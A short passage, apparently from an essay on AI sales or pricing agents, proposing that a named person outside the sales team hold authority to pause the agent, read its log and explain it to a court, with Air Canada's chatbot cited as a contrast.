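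One proposal is to make a named person outside the sales team responsible for the agent. This person needs the authority to pause the agent, access to its log and pay that does not rise with its prices. They should also be able to explain to a court how the agent works, which Air Canada never did for its chatbot. A small franchisee can't employ such a person, so the franchisor or the software vendor would have to provide one.
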